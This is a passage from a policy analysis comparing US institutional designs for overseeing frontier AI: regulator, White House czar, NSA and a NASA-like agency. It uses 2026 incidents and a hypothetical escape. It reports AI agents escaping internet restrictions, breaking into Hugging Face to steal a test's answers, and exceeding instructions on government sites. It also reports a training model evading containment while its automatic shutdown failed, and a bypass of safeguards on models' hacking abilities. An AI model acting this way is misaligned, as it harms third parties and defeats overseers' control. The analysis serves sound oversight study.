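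The public-records law covers the NSA, but a 1959 statute lets the agency withhold information about any of its activities. An ordinary regulator can also withhold a lot, especially since a 2019 Supreme Court decision made it easier to withhold information that companies normally keep private and hand over on a promise of confidentiality. Such information probably includes much of what an AI developer would tell a tester. A right to request records is therefore a poor substitute for a legal duty to publish results.

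### Who can go to court?

An ordinary agency that proposes a rule usually takes public comments for 30 to 60 days. It has to answer the important objections before it issues the final rule, and people harmed by the rule can then sue. A judge can set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its powers or gave no sensible explanation. The same law, the Administrative Procedure Act, would let a company challenge an order to withdraw a model.

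These duties apply even when the president can fire the agency's head, so they matter more after *Slaughter*. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, Trump's commerce secretary, decided to add a citizenship question to the census and said it would help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court blocked the question the next year because the evidence showed that his reason was "contrived". If a future commerce secretary suspended an AI model because its maker had annoyed the president, the company could cite that case to challenge the suspension.

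People who want a safety rule can sue too. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that required cars to have air bags or automatic seat belts. Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had not properly explained its decision.

It is much harder to sue an agency for failing to act than for acting. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An AI company could challenge a regulator in court for blocking its model, but members of the public would have little chance of forcing the regulator to block it. A regulator that wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore have a reason to be lenient. Congress could reduce the imbalance by requiring the regulator to give written reasons when it allows the release of a model that examiners had called dangerous, and by letting states challenge those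 reasons in court.

A czar does almost nothing that a company could challenge in court. Clayton's task force told companies in October to report incidents, but it did not propose a rule, take comments or set a penalty. A company that objected would probably have to wait until an agency punished it before it could sue. The law on rulemaking also does not apply to the president's own decisions.

Security agencies can skip public comment on military and foreign-affairs matters and may rely on secret evidence in court, but companies still have some protection. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

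An agency modelled on NASA could publish test results that AI companies would probably struggle to suppress in court. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency published a report concluding that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies sued, and a judge threw out much of the report, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2002 because the report did not itself require anyone to do anything. However, a company harmed by a badly run test would also struggle to get a judge to correct it, so the agency should let developers reply in the same report.

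An industry-funded body would need a government supervisor for its most severe penalties to survive a court challenge. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business without government review. A private AI standards body that tried to keep a model off the market would face the same objection.

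### Inspectors general and the GAO

The Commerce Department, NASA and the NSA have inspectors general, who can demand internal documents and report to Congress, but the White House has none. A president can remove inspectors general when he chooses, as the 2025 dismissals showed.

The GAO works for Congress, so it is more independent of the president. It can audit most agencies, and it publishes a regular review of NASA's biggest projects. But it had little success investigating the White House. In 2001 it asked which outsiders had met Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. Cheney refused to answer, so the GAO sued. A federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002, and the GAO did not appeal. Congress strengthened the GAO's right to sue for records in 2017, but it remains unclear how far that right applies to the White House. The GAO's access to intelligence agencies is also limited.

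| Design | Who can dismiss the head | Testimony to Congress | Public records | Court challenges | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, in or outside Commerce | The president | Yes, mostly in public | Yes, with exemptions for trade secrets and internal advice | Rules and orders | Inspector general and GAO |
| White House czar or NSC staff | The president | Often refused | Closed until years after the president leaves | Very little to challenge | No inspector general; GAO access uncertain |
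| Security agency such as the NSA | The president | Yes, often in secret | Very few | Possible, but secret evidence makes them harder | Inspector general; limited GAO access |
| Agency modelled on NASA | The president | Yes, mostly in public | Yes, with exemptions | Contracts and a few other decisions, rarely test results | Inspector general and GAO |
| Industry-funded body modelled on FINRA | Its board, or the supervisor for serious misconduct | By invitation or subpoena | No right to the body's own records | Appeal to the supervisor, then a court | GAO can review the supervisor |

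The president can dismiss the head in every design except the last, and even there can dismiss the supervisor's leaders. The designs now differ mainly in the other columns, where a regulator and an agency like NASA do best and a czar does worst.

### The testing centre's new bosses

An agency's formal lines of accountability can differ from how it works in practice. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by ABC News, that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

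The White House had been becoming more involved with the centre for months. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre with him.

Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise decisions on issues such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. They also feared that officials would alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out the policy. Others thought working closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

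The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, but sent a statement about the president's task force, the study he had commissioned from his science advisers and continued American leadership. In October, a White House official had cited coordination problems with Commerce. Those problems are a plausible reason for the new arrangement, but they do not explain why the centre stopped publishing.

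By August, members of Congress were asking about the missing reports. The centre had also lost two directors since April, and the head of NIST, its parent institute, was running both organisations. So when the White House took a closer interest, the centre had no permanent director to object and no recent reports that outsiders could check for signs of interference.

The AP did not report that anyone had changed a finding, and two anonymous sources are limited evidence even for the new arrangement. But the episode shows that being an "independent division" gave the centre little protection, because the administration could change whom the centre's staff answered to without a new law.

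A legal limit on dismissals might not have prevented this. The law firm Weil notes that the White House had considerable influence over the FTC even before *Slaughter*, when commissioners still formally had that protection. A permanent director with a legal duty to publish would probably have helped the centre more.

The arrangement also weakens the usual argument for presidential control. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If one of the centre's reports disappeared, Lutnick could blame the White House, while Kratsios and Cairncross could say the centre belongs to Commerce.

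## Who acted when dangerous models appeared in 2026

In June 2026 one letter from the commerce secretary led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, and no federal official publicly ordered it to stop anything. In September OpenAI chose to halt work on its most capable models. These events are the best evidence so far of how fast and with what authority the government can act on a dangerous model.

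### Claude Mythos and the June letter

Anthropic was the first to learn how good its Claude Mythos Preview model was at hacking, because its own staff had tested it. No federal law required the company to do anything about it. Anthropic withheld the model from the public, briefed the government and worked with other companies to repair the software flaws the model had found, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026).

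The White House took charge of the response. By 16 April officials were discussing how federal agencies might get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a decision the company was fighting in court. On 17 April White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, Axios reported. When reporters asked President Trump about the meeting, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

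Wiles and Bessent could arrange a meeting with Amodei quickly, but neither had legal power to decide who received the model. Later that month the White House objected to wider access to Mythos, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), but no law yet backed its objection.

Anthropic later released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This time another American company was the first to raise the alarm, telling senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled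 both models for everyone.

The letter relied mainly on a 2018 export control law. Mayer Brown calls this use of the law unprecedented, because Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also told industry in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it. By the end of the month, a customer with employees in Canada had sued.

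Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also disputed the evidence. The company said officials had described only a narrow bypass, and only verbally. It also said other public models could find the same minor flaws. The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

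Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to steps that would make Fable's hacking ability harder to abuse, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". Another company would not have learned from that explanation how to avoid a similar letter.

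After a request from the administration, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model on 26 June only to customers the government had cleared, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI's executives told WIRED that they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but could not say how officials chose (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). The United States briefly had something like a licensing system for AI, without a statute, published rules or a right of appeal.

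The June letter shows that a department with legal power can act as abruptly as a White House czar. But export law was poorly suited to the problem, because if the safeguards really were too weak, an American criminal could have exploited them as easily as a foreign one.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, raised the alarm in July after OpenAI's models broke into its systems to steal the answers to a test of the models' hacking ability.

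- 26 May: OpenAI's agents first get past the limits on their internet access, according to Casar (2026), a letter to the company from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat.
- 27 June and 5 July: OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity. Both times the tests continue.
- 9 to 13 July: The agents attack Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.
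- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement. It does not know who was responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI says that its models did it.
- 23 July: A White House official tells Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has been briefed and is monitoring the situation (Rozen).

OpenAI had the best chance to prevent the attack. Its on-call staff traced the June alert to the agents but decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company later conceded that it could have responded sooner based on early signs.

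It is less clear when OpenAI understood what had happened and whom it told. OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had found the activity. Reuters' sources said the company noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because the team could have found the activity on its own after the FBI was notified. The FBI would not tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had contacted federal authorities, and Casar complained that OpenAI's written reply to Congress did not name any agency it had informed.

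A California law, SB 53, already required frontier developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury (Goodwin, 2025). But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). About 700 agents took part in the attack, which a state official told a hearing in August "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the law would have exempted that report from public-records requests.

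Congress mostly wrote letters. On 31 July Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, and Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. On 10 August Rep. Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked for logs of the agents' actions (Rep. Casar's office (2026)). OpenAI replied three weeks later without the logs. Casar called the answer "insufficient" but could not compel a better one, because committee chairs from the majority party control most House subpoenas.

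OpenAI referred Casar to published accounts, including one by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from their work. But the groups had six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first escapes in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The National Transportation Safety Board would not accept such terms from an airline and has the legal authority to refuse them.

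Stronger demands came later. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and by September the Senate was also investigating. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add model-containment rules to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee vote on the bill in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December.

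In the meantime the companies decided for themselves what to change. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that had led the attack, and in August it paused some training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, whose models had also entered real systems during tests, concluded the same month that it needed no pause if it followed its own safeguards. OpenAI may have been too cautious or Anthropic too bold, but no official had the job of comparing their evidence.

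### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

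OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and running them with tools, until 1 October. The public heard about the pause several days after it began. The company said it would resume after checking its repairs and trying again to defeat them, and would retrain the model involved from the start.

The government had no part in OpenAI's decision to pause training. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company did warn federal agencies about separate incidents from the summer, in which its agents exceeded their instructions while collecting government data. But OpenAI chose when to stop and what would count as safe enough to restart. Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

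The pause is good evidence that a company can act faster than any official, since only its staff could have ended the run that day. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has since built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The pause is weaker evidence that companies will keep pausing voluntarily, because OpenAI was under heavy public pressure after Hugging Face and the pause lasted only 11 days. A company that expected to lose its lead during a six-month pause would find the decision much harder.

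### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used an older power, the subpoena. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation it had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

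The FTC's authority over unfair and deceptive practices dates from 1938. OpenAI declined to give Casar its logs, but a company can't simply decline an FTC subpoena, because the FTC can ask a judge to enforce it. So the subpoenas support the view that existing agencies can do more than they have done.

The FTC has to connect a safety failure to the treatment of consumers, for example by showing that a company made false promises about its safeguards. It is also slow. It opened an investigation into Facebook's handling of personal data in March 2018 and announced a $5 billion penalty in July 2019, and that penalty depended on Facebook having broken an order it accepted in 2012. An investigation that long might well improve how companies behave, but it would come too late to stop a model that is already loose.

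### A hypothetical escape under four designs

Suppose engineers at an American AI company discover on a Monday morning that an unreleased model got onto the internet overnight and entered the systems of a payroll firm and a university. Nobody is hurt. The engineers stop the model, but the company wants to resume training it on Wednesday because a rival is close behind.

The table assumes that each body has its usual powers and that Congress has set the regulator's reporting deadline at 24 hours. An asterisk marks anything that would need a new law.

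| | Standalone regulator | White House czar | Security agency (the NSA) | Agency modelled on NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting it up | Act of Congress* | President's signature | Already exists | Act of Congress* |
| Who is notified | The regulator, within 24 hours* | The czar, though the company faces no set penalty for silence | The NSA, if the company calls | The agency, if the company or an engineer reports it |
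| Who can inspect | The regulator's examiners* | Other agencies' experts, if the company agrees | NSA experts, if the company agrees | The agency's scientists, if the company agrees |
| Who can order a halt | The regulator* | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can appeal | The company, to the regulator and then a court* | There is no order to appeal | There is no order to appeal | There is no order to appeal |
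| What the public learns | The order and the reasons for it, if the law requires publication* | Whatever the White House announces | Very little | A general lesson, perhaps months later |

On Monday morning, only the company knows, unless one of the victims has noticed. No official could help stop the model in time, except possibly a government evaluator already working in the building, as the SAFE AI draft proposes.

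If the company calls the White House on Monday afternoon, a czar could have the FBI, the NSA and the Commerce Department on the phone within an hour or two. The NSA could start checking whether foreign spies had noticed the same way out. A regulator might still be waiting for the report, since the company has until Tuesday to file it. An agency modelled on NASA could start drafting a warning to other developers without naming the company.

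On Tuesday and Wednesday, someone has to decide whether training can resume. A regulator could forbid it, but only if Congress had written the power broadly enough. The July FRONTIER text requires a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which would be hard to show from two minor break-ins. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not apply, because the company is not releasing anything. SAFE AI's rules on internal use fit the case best.

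A czar could ask the company to wait, and it might well agree. If it refused, the czar could ask Commerce for another letter like the one in June. That would keep foreign employees away from the model, but the company's American staff could probably go on training it.

In the second week, the regulator's examiners have the logs and are questioning the engineers, and the company has asked for a hearing. The czar's task force has met, heard the company's account and asked for a better reporting standard. The NSA may have written an excellent classified analysis. An agency like NASA could try to reproduce the failure in its own laboratory if the company lent it the model.

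On the FRONTIER timetable, the regulator would have confirmed or dropped its order by about the sixth week, and the company could then go to court. Under the other designs, the company would probably have been training again for weeks by the second or third month. The agency modelled on NASA might publish the most useful account of what went wrong, though it could not require anyone to read it.

A czar could respond fastest but would have no power over an AI company. A regulator would have that power, but Congress has not created one, and passing the statute would be slow. Once it existed, a regulator could act quickly, because an official with statutory authority can sign an order in an afternoon, as Lutnick did.

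### Could any of the designs have emergency powers?

Supporters of the other designs can reply, correctly as a matter of law, that Congress could write an emergency power into any of them. A short law could let the czar, the NSA's director or the head of a NASA-like agency suspend a model for 72 hours. That would remove the most obvious gap in the table.

However, officials need timely information to use an emergency power well. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration could have grounded the plane that day. It waited until 13 March, after most other countries had acted, because it first wanted evidence linking the crash to an earlier one in Indonesia. An official overseeing AI would often have less information. Australia's government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got past the restrictions on one of its websites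 in June, so no emergency power could have helped it before then. Any power to halt would therefore have to come with a duty to report incidents within a day.

The power to suspend models would also change the body that received it. A czar would need technical staff to examine the evidence, and Congress would have to provide a right of appeal. The NSA might have to defend a suspension with evidence the company could not see. Engineers might stop confiding in a NASA-like agency if it could shut down their project, just as pilots were wary of the aviation regulator.

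A president could appoint a czar without waiting for Congress, but the czar could not stop a model until Congress acted.
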